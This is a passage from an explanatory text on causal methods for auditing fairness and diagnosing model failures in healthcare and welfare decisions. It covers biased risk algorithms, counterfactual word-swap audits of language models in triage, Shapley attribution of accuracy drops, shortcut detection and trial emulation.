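Counterfactual fairness also treats every effect of group membership as unfair. That seems too strict for some mediators, such as a qualification that a job requires. Path-specific versions let the institution exempt the paths it considers legitimate. A weaker version, counterfactual parity, requires only that the average decision stay the same when group membership changes. A rule that added seven points to half of the applicants born abroad and subtracted seven from the others would satisfy it, even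 though the rule would treat every one of them unequally.

The individual standard concerns what would have happened to a particular person, so it belongs to the top level of Pearl's ladder and depends on the equations as well as the graph. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that a causal framework is useful because it makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. It also warns that ideas of fairness that conflict with the real causal relationships can have undesirable results.

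Nobody can intervene on a person's race or birthplace, yet the identification assumptions require a well-defined action. "Had she been born elsewhere" could mean a different passport or an entirely different life. Analysts avoid some of this difficulty by studying something people can change, such as the information on a form.

### When the model predicts the wrong outcome

A gap can also come from the outcome a model learns to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted future healthcare costs as a measure of need. As Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, historical spending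 on Black patients was lower, so the algorithm assigned them lower risk than White patients who were no sicker.

The algorithm didn't use race, but among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

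The original model predicted cost, as its developers intended. Cost depends on both illness and access to care, so a model that predicts it well has to reflect both. Testing the original model's accuracy separately for Black and White patients would have revealed little, because the test would have compared its predictions with cost. Diagnoses are a better measure of need, but they also depend somewhat on access to care, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor finds it.

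### Why accuracy tables can mislead

Many audits compare a model's accuracy across groups and treat a difference as evidence of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the groups themselves differ, even the best possible model will usually be more accurate for some than for others.

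Suppose that in both groups, some patients have a 5% risk of a disease and the rest have a 40% risk. A model with accurate estimates of these risks predicts "no disease" for everyone, so it is right for 95% of the low-risk patients and 60% of the high-risk ones. If 80% of group A but only 40% of group B is low-risk, the model's accuracy is 88% for group A and 74% for group B. No model with the same information could be more accurate for group B.

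Pfohl and colleagues also suggest comparing each group with the whole population, reweighted to match the group's mix of patients. In this example, the reweighted accuracy for group B's mix is 74%, so the mix explains the whole difference. But a very poor model can also pass this test. If it ignores group membership and makes the same bad predictions for similar patients in both groups, reweighting will remove the difference without revealing the errors.

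Selection causes a more serious problem, because it can make a biased model look accurate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each group have a disease, and all 100 see a doctor and so appear in the medical records. All the healthy people in group A also appear in the records, but only half of those in group B do. The recorded disease rate is 10% in group A and 100/550, or 18%, in group B. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated on the records for both groups, but it overstates the true risk in group B by a factor of almost two.

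No test on those records can reveal this. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model for the records still works in the full population if selection depends only on the model's inputs. This no longer holds when selection depends on the outcome together with group membership or other patient characteristics. Analysts therefore have to state how people came to be in the data before they can interpret the accuracy table or the alternative tests.

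In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) compared deaths in intensive care between Indigenous and other patients in Australia, and between Black and White patients in the United States. Minority patients were younger when admitted, but they had worse chronic health and were more often emergency admissions. With these differences held equal, minority patients were more likely to survive, so the direct effect of minority status appeared protective.

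The researchers think that people with poor access to primary care more often end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment could have prevented. These patients are likely to survive, so their admission lowers the death rate among minority patients. The researchers therefore don't conclude that intensive care units treated minority patients better. If this explanation is right, the remedy lies in primary care, and a hospital that looked only at its own death rates would see no problem.

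### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), which it reported with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model did not use nationality or gender, but in tests it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. This gap shrank after the city reweighted the training data.

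The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

The invented fraud score shows how a correction can reverse a gap. Suppose the agency subtracts ten points from the scores of applicants born abroad, which makes the two groups' averages equal. Later it starts requesting foreign records itself, and the difference in missing documents disappears. The original formula would now produce a gap of only five points, so with the correction, applicants born in the country score five points higher on average than those born abroad. An agency that had reduced the effect of missing documents directly wouldn't have this problem. It is unclear whether something similar happened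 in Amsterdam, and chance may have contributed. Past investigations are also a poor guide to the applications that nobody investigated, which is the selective labels problem again.

### Gaps in what language models generate

A fraud score replaces only the equation for the decision and takes real applicants' ages and documents as inputs. A language model can also generate the applicant, including her age, education and income, so its representation of a group can differ from reality at several points. Plečko extends the decomposition to this case by replacing real mechanisms with the model's own in stages.

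1. Start with survey data on real people, including their race, age, sex, education, income and the outcome.
2. Keep everything except the outcome, and have the language model supply that.
3. Keep only race, age and sex, and have the model supply education, income and the outcome.
4. Have the model supply everything.

At each stage, the analyst calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects and compares them with those in the survey. To get the model's answers, Plečko asks it to write a short story about a person, such as a 24-year-old White woman, and to mention her education, income and whether she smokes marijuana every month. Another language model then extracts the answers from the story.

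Plečko tested ten open-weight models on three American surveys, using 8,192 people from each. The next table shows two of the larger discrepancies. The figures are differences in percentage points between minority (Black or Hispanic) and White people, and the last column is the sum of the other three.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use, survey | −3.8 | +0.2 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
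| Same, with Gemma 3 27B supplying outcome, education and income | +4.3 | −0.4 | +6.7 | +10.6 |
| Diabetes, survey | +5.7 | +2.7 | −5.2 | +3.2 |
| Same, with Qwen 3.5 27B supplying everything | −1.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 | −9.7 |

The survey shows less marijuana use among minorities once age, sex, education and income are equal, but Gemma's stories show more. Qwen's stories reverse the real pattern for diabetes, which could matter if someone used the model to decide whom to screen.

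Across the three surveys, most of the real effects put the disadvantaged group at a further disadvantage. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of these effects were larger in the model than in reality, and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign. Models from the same developer were no more alike than expected by chance, so auditing one may reveal little about the others.

The method still needs a person to draw the causal graph. It also measures what a model writes in a story, and the model might behave differently when given a real patient's notes.

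### What changing one word can identify

A more direct test gives a model the same case twice and changes only a demographic word. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this in *Disparity Laundering* with 120 real emergency cases. Teams of five copies of a language model discussed each case and chose one of five levels of urgency. The researchers ran each combination of five model families and four communication patterns three times, for 60 runs in total.

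In 57 of the 60 runs, the patients labelled Black received more urgent triage on average than the same patients labelled White. In the other three, the averages were equal. The gaps were small, averaging between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level depending on the combination, which is equivalent to moving two to seven of every 100 patients up by one level. Before any discussion, changing the label moved 574 of 7,200 individual readings by at least one level, and in 462 of these the Black version was more urgent.

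Accuracy was almost the same for both versions, so an accuracy table would not have shown the pattern. Wang and colleagues consider the pattern harmful, even though it appears to favour Black patients, because it makes care depend on a label and uses up limited emergency resources.

Their attempts to fix the problem show that race affected the final decision indirectly. Removing all mention of race from the material used for that decision changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because race had already influenced the mediators, which were the urgency levels that the individual models passed on. Asking every model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

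Removing the patient's race from every model's copy of the case necessarily closes the gap, and it barely affected accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each model on the team a different demographic version of the patient. When all the models could read each other's answers, this reduced the disagreement between those shown a Black patient and those shown a White one by 67% to 94%. But deleting the label is simpler, and it seems better when race appears nowhere else in the notes.

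Because the researchers choose the word and hold the rest of the text fixed, confounding can't explain the result. The test identifies the direct effect of the word on the model's output. For the fraud score, it would find two points of the ten-point gap. If the agency deleted the birthplace term, the test would find no effect, but an eight-point gap would remain. The test also misses any effect of race on what doctors wrote in the notes, and it can't show whether patients in either group receive the right care.

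A word that indicates a patient's gender can also carry medical information. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same description of headaches, nausea and blurred vision, and varied the patient's age and gender. The models recommended the emergency room less often for young women than for men of the same age. They tended to diagnose the women with a condition that is more common in women of childbearing age, while for the men they raised the possibility of a mass in the brain. Using that statistic to suggest a diagnosis may be reasonable, but using it to rule out an urgent examination could be dangerous. Swapping the patient's gender measures the combined effect of both uses, so a doctor has to judge which part is a mistake.

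The measured effect of a patient detail also depends on the comparison case. Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on triage of children by adding one phrase, such as "uninsured" or a note that the family needs an interpreter. They told the models to ignore such details, but one model still changed its answer in 16.0% of comparisons, and a version of it fine-tuned for triage did so in 5.3%. Larger models and medical ones weren't consistently more stable. The baseline had no added phrase, so some changes may be reactions to extra text. Comparing against cases with an irrelevant phrase of similar length would help separate those reactions from the effect of the detail itself.

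### When causal graphs disagree

Everything except the word swap depends on a causal graph, which people can dispute. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on the graph. They used three procedures to learn graphs from the same American income dataset, then looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary.

The PC procedure, which uses tests of statistical independence, found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones. GES, which searches for the graph with the best overall score, also found a direct path from sex but none from race. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, could determine the direction of every link in only one path, from marital status to salary. No path from any of the four characteristics appeared in all three graphs. An auditor who ran only GES might report that race has no effect on salary,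 although the result shows only that one procedure found no path in one dataset.

This is a strong argument against letting software choose the graph. It is weaker evidence that informed people would disagree as much, because they can use facts that the procedures didn't have, such as that salary can't cause someone's age. Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three graphs are equally credible. They also point out that the data contain no direct measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so no procedure could draw a path through them.

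One reply is to calculate how much the conclusion could change if the assumptions were wrong. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects when there is a hidden factor. The direct effect is the difference between two terms, so its upper bound is the highest plausible value of the first minus the lowest plausible value of the second. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also gives ranges, for the effects of race on a reoffending risk score.

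In the fraud example, suppose that parents' education, which the agency doesn't record, affects both who emigrates and how well people keep their papers. If it accounts for up to 40% of the difference in missing documents, the indirect and spurious parts are each between 3 and 5 points and add up to 8. Even if the indirect part is only 3 points, the agency would have good reason to help people obtain documents, so this uncertainty needn't delay a decision.

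Zanna and colleagues propose Causal Cards, short documents that accompany a claim about fairness, so that decision makers see the bounds. Each card records the claim and the decision it concerns, the causal models considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives. It also labels the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the institution did in response. In their card for the income data, they reject any firm claim about a discriminatory path that is based on only one of the three graphs.

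Nobody has tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards well. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want approval for a system and emphasise it when they want to delay a remedy. The researchers also have no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include, and a card that considered only convenient graphs would look as thorough as one that considered all the plausible ones.

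The classification applies to each claim separately, not to the whole graph, so the welfare agency could act immediately on the two direct points, which it could record as stable because anyone can read them in the formula. It would record the split between documents and age as assumption-sensitive. In the record of its response, the agency would state whether a missing foreign document should count against an applicant at all, and give its reasons.

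## Finding why a deployed model fails

The methods that divide a gap between two groups can also divide a gap between two years or two hospitals. If a model becomes less accurate after deployment, its developers can compare the old records with the new ones and estimate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from each change.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Then a neighbouring hospital closes, and the share of patients aged 70 or over doubles. Around the same time, the hospital starts sending nurses to visit discharged patients, most of them older. The visits prevent many returns that the model still predicts.

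| Invented figures | Share of patients before | Share after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 80% | 60% | 94% | 89% |
| 70 or over | 20% | 40% | 74% | 54% |

Overall accuracy falls from 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90% to 0.6 × 89% + 0.4 × 54% = 75%.

### Replacing one mechanism at a time

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, developed a way to divide such a change among its causes. They start with a causal graph and write the data as a product of mechanisms, each of which describes how one variable depends on its direct causes:

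P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

The invented hospital has two mechanisms: the patient mix, P(X), and the link from patients' features to their outcomes, P(Y | X). The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much the result changes at each step. For example, Budhathoki and colleagues found that the income gap between men and women in American census data from 1994 came mainly from differences in occupation between men and women with the same education.

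Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied the idea to a model's performance. The hospital needs four numbers.

| Accuracy | Old link | New link |
|---|---|---|
| Old patient mix | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| New patient mix | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The change in the mix costs 0.04 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes after the change in the link. The link costs 0.08 if it changes first and 0.11 if it changes second. Averaging over both orders, as SHAP does for a model's inputs, gives each mechanism its Shapley share:

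mix: (0.04 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.055

link: (0.08 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.095

The shares add up to the 0.15 loss in accuracy. A mechanism that didn't change gets zero, and so does one that changed without affecting accuracy. A share can also have the opposite sign if a change made the model more accurate and partly offset the loss from another.

The values 0.86 and 0.82 never occurred, so the analyst has to estimate them by reweighting records. Counting each older patient in the old records twice, and each younger one 0.75 times, gives 0.86. Zhang and colleagues get these weights from a classifier that learns to tell new records from old ones. In two samples of equal size, two thirds of the older patients are in the new one, so the odds that an older patient's record is new are 2 to 1, and the weight is 2. For the link, the weight is

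w = (odds that a record is new, given X and Y) / (odds that it is new, given X alone)

which is above 1 for outcomes that have become more common among similar patients.

### What each cause calls for

The model has always performed worse for older patients, and the hospital now has more of them. If the change in patients' ages were the only problem, the old records would still be valid, and the hospital could retrain the model with more records of older patients or give more weight to the ones it already has.

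The model needs outcomes from after the nurse visits began, or a new input that records whether a nurse will visit. More old records won't help, because they describe a hospital without nurse visits. The hospital should also check how it chooses whom to visit. If nurses visit patients because the model predicted a high risk for them, the fall in accuracy may mean that the visits work, as with the sepsis alert in an earlier section.

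The accuracy a repair would recover can differ from the Shapley share of the change it reverses. Returning the link to its old form would raise accuracy from 0.75 to 0.86, a gain of 0.11, while its Shapley share is 0.095. The two changes lower accuracy by 0.04 and 0.08 separately, and by a further 0.03 when both are present. The Shapley formula splits this 0.03 between them, but undoing either change recovers all of it. A hospital that can afford only one repair should therefore look at the four accuracies as well as the shares.

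### Tests on hospital data

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on records from four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to four in the South. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance in this setting, so they first removed some older patients from the Midwestern records to create a larger drop. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages.

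The researchers then trained a new model with more records of older Midwestern patients, which reduced the loss by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the South alone or on both regions together, because they had limited themselves to 250 Southern patients. The test shows that the method can find a planted fault, but the correct explanation for the other 70% of the loss is unknown.

In a second test, on tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images rather than in the link between images and tumours.

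*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova et al., 2025) extended the method to models that outline brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis. Such a model can seem to fail at a new hospital because the scanners produce different images, or because the experts there draw the outlines differently. The data covered 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. The researchers trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against the others', and in a separate experiment trained on three centres and tested on the fourth.

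The table shows how much each mechanism contributed to the loss, in percent. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, and F1 is a second measure of accuracy.

| What changed | Annotation, Dice | Scanners, Dice | Annotation, F1 | Scanners, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 12.8 ± 14.8 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| Imaging centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 8.4 ± 9.8 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

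In each experiment, the mechanism that the researchers had set out to change made the larger contribution. But for the Dice score, every spread is larger than its average, so the method might well give the wrong answer for a single hospital. The method also attributed part of the failure to the scanners when only the annotator was supposed to differ. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have outlined different patients or changed their habits over time. They want to test the method on simulated data, where the true contributions are known.

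The distinction matters even with numbers this rough. If annotation explains the loss, the model may be outlining lesions as well as ever, and the hospital should agree on rules for outlining them, because adjusting the scanners would not help.

### Which patients lose accuracy

A model can lose much more accuracy for some subgroups than it does on average. In the invented hospital, the change in the link lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points for younger patients and by 20 for older patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method for finding such subgroups and explaining their losses.

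SHIFT first tests whether any subgroup lost more than a tolerable amount of accuracy because the patient mix changed, and whether any did because the link changed. The user decides how large a subgroup has to be and how much loss is tolerable. The method uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it, so a pattern that arose by chance in the search is unlikely to pass. SHIFT always changes the mix first instead of averaging over the possible orders. In the invented hospital, this would assign 0.04 to the mix and 0.11 to the link.

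If a subgroup fails the test, SHIFT checks whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the loss. This doesn't require a causal graph of all the variables.

Singh and colleagues took a readmission model that an academic hospital had trained, applied it to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients, and used SHIFT to examine the drop in accuracy. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both the change in patient mix and the change in how patients' characteristics related to readmission. Singh and colleagues suspected that the variable meant different things in the two datasets, and they found that the hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected the extraction, which retraining the model would not have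 done, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss from the patient mix.

Another test of SHIFT used a model that predicted public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. Average accuracy fell by 13.7%, and in a subgroup with about half of the people it fell by 19.4%. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables raised its overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after full retraining. The intervals for these two results overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But in one subgroup, the AUC was 0.418 after full retraining, which is worse than guessing, and 0.664 after the targeted update.

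SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when the data can't rule it out, so a long list may only mean that there were too few records. The method can also miss real losses. In one simulation with 8,000 records, it detected a harmful change in the link 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for the two standard tests that Singh and colleagues tried.

### One statistical shift, several causes

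Statisticians usually classify a distribution shift by which probabilities change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes four basic types.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | The patients are older |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X) | Doctors treat the disease differently |
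| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | The disease is more common, with the same symptoms |
| Anti-causal feature shift | P(X \| Y) | P(Y) | A new scanner shows the same disease differently |

They argue that this classification isn't enough to choose a repair, because the same statistical change can have any of several causes. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital where the inputs have a different distribution. Researchers reweight the data, which barely helps, and then discover that the hospital uses different monitors.

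Suppose the model warns doctors when blood pressure is below 100, and readings at the second hospital are on average ten points lower. If the monitors there read ten points too low, a patient whose true pressure is 105 appears as 95 and sets off a warning. Adding ten points to each reading fixes this. Reweighting the old records towards low readings doesn't, because in those records a recorded 95 was a true 95. But if the patients are sicker, adding ten points would turn a true 95 into 105 and prevent a warning that doctors need. The lower readings could also come from selection, if nurses record blood pressure only for patients who look unwell.

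The average reading is the same in all three cases. To distinguish them, the hospital could use both kinds of monitor on the same patients and ask nurses which patients' pressure they record. Butler and colleagues also warn that the meaning of a recorded outcome can change. A revised definition of sepsis, for example, replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure. COVID-19 had no diagnostic code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress.

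A causal graph can reveal some of these problems before deployment. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, using prescriptions of the drug donepezil as an input. If the model is trained at a clinic that prescribes donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, it will treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is close, and would overstate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. Adding an arrow from the clinic's policy to the prescription shows developers that this input is unstable, even if they have data from only one clinic.

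### When the attribution is wrong

All of this depends on the direction of the causal arrows. Suppose an infection causes fever in 80% of infected patients, and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever. If the infection rate rises from 10% to 30%, only one mechanism has changed. An analyst who draws the arrow from fever to infection will see two changes, because the share of patients with fever rises from 17% to 31% and the risk of infection given fever rises from 47% to 77%. The hospital might then collect new test results to re-estimate the risk of infection given fever.

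With the right graph, updating the prediction requires only the new infection rate. The old odds of infection for a patient with fever were 8 to 9. Multiplying them by the ratio of the new background odds to the old, (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) = 3.86, gives the correct 77%. When Zhang and colleagues reversed an arrow in a simulation, their method also divided the loss between the wrong graph's two mechanisms. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that records alone often can't determine the graph, and in that case they can't determine the Shapley shares either. The graph must also be the same in both datasets, an assumption that *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) states explicitly.

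Another problem is that accuracy estimates are imprecise when few new outcomes are known. If the invented hospital knows the outcomes of 250 new patients, the 95% interval around the model's accuracy of 75% runs from about 70% to 80%. For the 100 older patients among them, it runs from 44% to 64%. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that two samples will differ slightly even if nothing has changed, so the analysis can still partly blame a mechanism that stayed the same. They recommend first testing whether each mechanism changed and combining the old and new records for those that apparently didn't. But such a test can easily miss a real change in a small sample.

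The hospital could estimate the 0.86 without any new outcomes, because the estimate requires only the new patients' ages and the old outcomes. But it could not detect that the link had lowered performance by another 11 points. Outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and in courts some never do.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the mechanisms change independently and that the data include every relevant variable. Suppose the hospital's new patients are poorer, poverty raises both blood pressure and the chance of returning, and the records don't include income. The patient mix and the link between blood pressure and returning will both appear to have changed, although the only difference is who the patients are. The hospital might then search for a change in its care that never happened. Butler and colleagues think that shifts in healthcare usually involve several changes at once, and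 that some causes, such as a new workflow or different professional habits, may be hard to represent in a graph.

### Shortcuts

Sometimes a model fails at a new hospital because of a fault it had from the start, such as relying on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the condition in the training data but is neither a cause nor a symptom of it. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so such a model may recognise patients who already have a diagnosis and miss those who need one.

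Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same hospitals as the training images and contain the same cue. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, which covers 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, standard testing overestimated accuracy on outside data by an average of 20%. The study attributes this to shortcuts based on how hospitals acquired the data, though differences between patients may also explain some of the gap.

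In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe G-AUDIT, a method they developed with researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration to look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the clinic.

Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the diagnosis Y:

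utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of all images come from a clinic where 80% of lesions are malignant, and half from one where 20% are. Without knowing the clinic, the uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is 1 bit. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28 bits before G-AUDIT adjusts for chance.

Detectability measures how well a neural network can predict the attribute from the image. Even if the clinic has high utility, it poses no risk when nothing in the image reveals which clinic the image came from. If the disease affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks for malignant and benign lesions, because a single network might guess the clinic just by recognising cancer.

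They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes are properties of the image rather than the patient. Drenkow and colleagues think that image size may reveal the camera or the clinic. The network could still detect the original size after they had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. An audit of only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes with the highest scores. The zero for skin colour means that skin colour carries almost no information about malignancy in this dataset, but it doesn't show that a model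 would work equally well on all skin.

To estimate the damage a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how strongly it was associated with the diagnosis in the models' training data. They then tested the models on images in which the mark indicated the opposite diagnosis. When the association was as strong as that of the riskiest real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its meaning reversed completely. In most new clinics, a shortcut would probably become uninformative rather than reverse.

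A high score also doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature. A test may be missing because a doctor judged the patient to be well, or because of the hospital's routine. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to medical experts to decide which attributes a model may reasonably use.

### Editing the image

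G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes, and it doesn't test whether a particular model uses them. Researchers can test this by editing an image and rerunning the model, much as auditors change one word in a patient's notes.

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* describes such an audit of a skin cancer classifier. In its training images from the ISIC collection, coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions, so a model could classify the images with patches correctly from the patch alone. When the researchers inserted a patch next to a malignant lesion, the classifier's prediction could change to benign. They also digitally replaced the patches in the training images with artificial skin, and a classifier trained on the edited images relied less on patches.

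Such an edit shows that a cue affects the model's output, which G-AUDIT's scores can't establish. But someone has to suspect the cue first, and testing a second model means repeating the edits. The two methods therefore work best together, with G-AUDIT screening many recorded attributes at once and image editing testing the suspicious ones that are easy to add or remove, such as a coloured patch. The traces of a particular camera may be harder to remove because they can be spread across the whole image.

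Removing a cue can also remove real information. Butler and colleagues discuss the marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. These marks reflect the doctor's opinion, since they depend partly on how the lesion looks, but they also reflect each clinic's habits. A model trained on images without the marks may be less accurate at its original clinic but more reliable elsewhere. If developers have images from several clinics with different habits, they can instead train the model to ignore features that vary with the clinic.

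Replacing the patch with artificial skin can give a misleading result, since the artificial skin isn't perfect and its texture may affect the model's prediction. Researchers could check for this by replacing a same-sized area of ordinary skin with artificial skin. If the prediction changes as much as it did when they removed the patch, the patch wasn't the reason for the change.

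## Checking a simulation against trials and live use

Nobody can check a simulation case by case, because each patient or defendant has only one observed outcome. But people can check other predictions that follow from the methods behind the simulation. Some of these checks need only old records, while others require putting the new rule into use.

### Outcomes the action can't affect

A negative control is an outcome that the action can't affect but the suspected confounder can. The analyst repeats the analysis with this outcome, and any effect beyond chance must come from bias.

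In one version of the invented hospital, the treatment doesn't work but appears to, because doctors often withhold it from frail patients and the records omit frailty. Suppose 40% of frail patients and 20% of the others fell in the year before admission. Then 75 of the 300 treated severe patients (25%) fell that year, compared with 35 of the 100 untreated ones (35%). The treatment can't have prevented falls that had already happened, so the two groups weren't comparable.

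Finding no difference in the control rules out only confounders that would have affected it. The vasopressin study used deaths in odd and even hours as its control. Frailty doesn't affect whether a patient dies in an odd or even hour, so this check could expose some errors in the analysis but not hidden differences in frailty.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials, provides some evidence on control outcomes. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) report in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* that 83% of 35 control outcomes came out as expected. These included negative controls and outcomes with a known effect, such as the raised risk of ketoacidosis with some diabetes drugs.

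However, the controls were a poor guide to whether the main estimate was right. Five of the six emulations with a failed control still agreed well with their trials. In an emulation of a lung disease trial, the control passed, with a hazard ratio of 1.09 for pneumonia. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. But the main estimate from the claims data was 1.13, which suggested harm, while the trial had found 0.85, which suggested benefit.

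### Methods with different assumptions

Outcome modelling, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all gave the same wrong answer about the useless treatment, because all three assume no unmeasured confounding. Agreement between methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses.

Suppose severely ill patients see whichever of two doctors is on shift. One doctor treats 90% of them and the other treats 50%. If treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 30%, their patients' death rates should be 32% and 40%. If treatment does nothing, both rates should be about 35%. Hidden frailty doesn't distort the comparison as long as frail patients are equally likely to see either doctor. Researchers used the same idea to compare strict and lenient judges.

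If this comparison and the adjusted analysis agree, hidden frailty is unlikely to explain the result, because it would have to bias both by about the same amount. But the doctor who treats more patients may also provide better care in other ways. The two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because the comparison of doctors measures the effect only for patients whose treatment depends on who is on shift. Zhao recommends reporting such disagreements instead of choosing the most favourable estimate.

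### Emulating a trial that already exists

A more demanding check is whether the records can reproduce the result of a real trial. RCT-DUPLICATE chose 30 completed trials and two that were still running, all with treatments, outcomes and main confounders that could be measured in claims data. For each trial, it registered a protocol before comparing outcomes, then used more than 100 characteristics to match people starting one drug with people starting another.

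Adjustment often brought the emulated result closer to the trial's. In the emulation of one diabetes trial, the hazard ratio was 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after, compared with 0.87 in the trial.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The table shows how well the results agreed.

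| | Pairs | Correlation | Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, closer designs | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, less close designs | 16 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% |
| Wang and colleagues, closer designs | 62 | 0.83 | 79% |

The correlation of 0.93 is encouraging, but the researchers developed their measure of closeness after encountering problems in the emulations. The correlations are also fragile, as removing one or two unusual pairs from the full set of 32 gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

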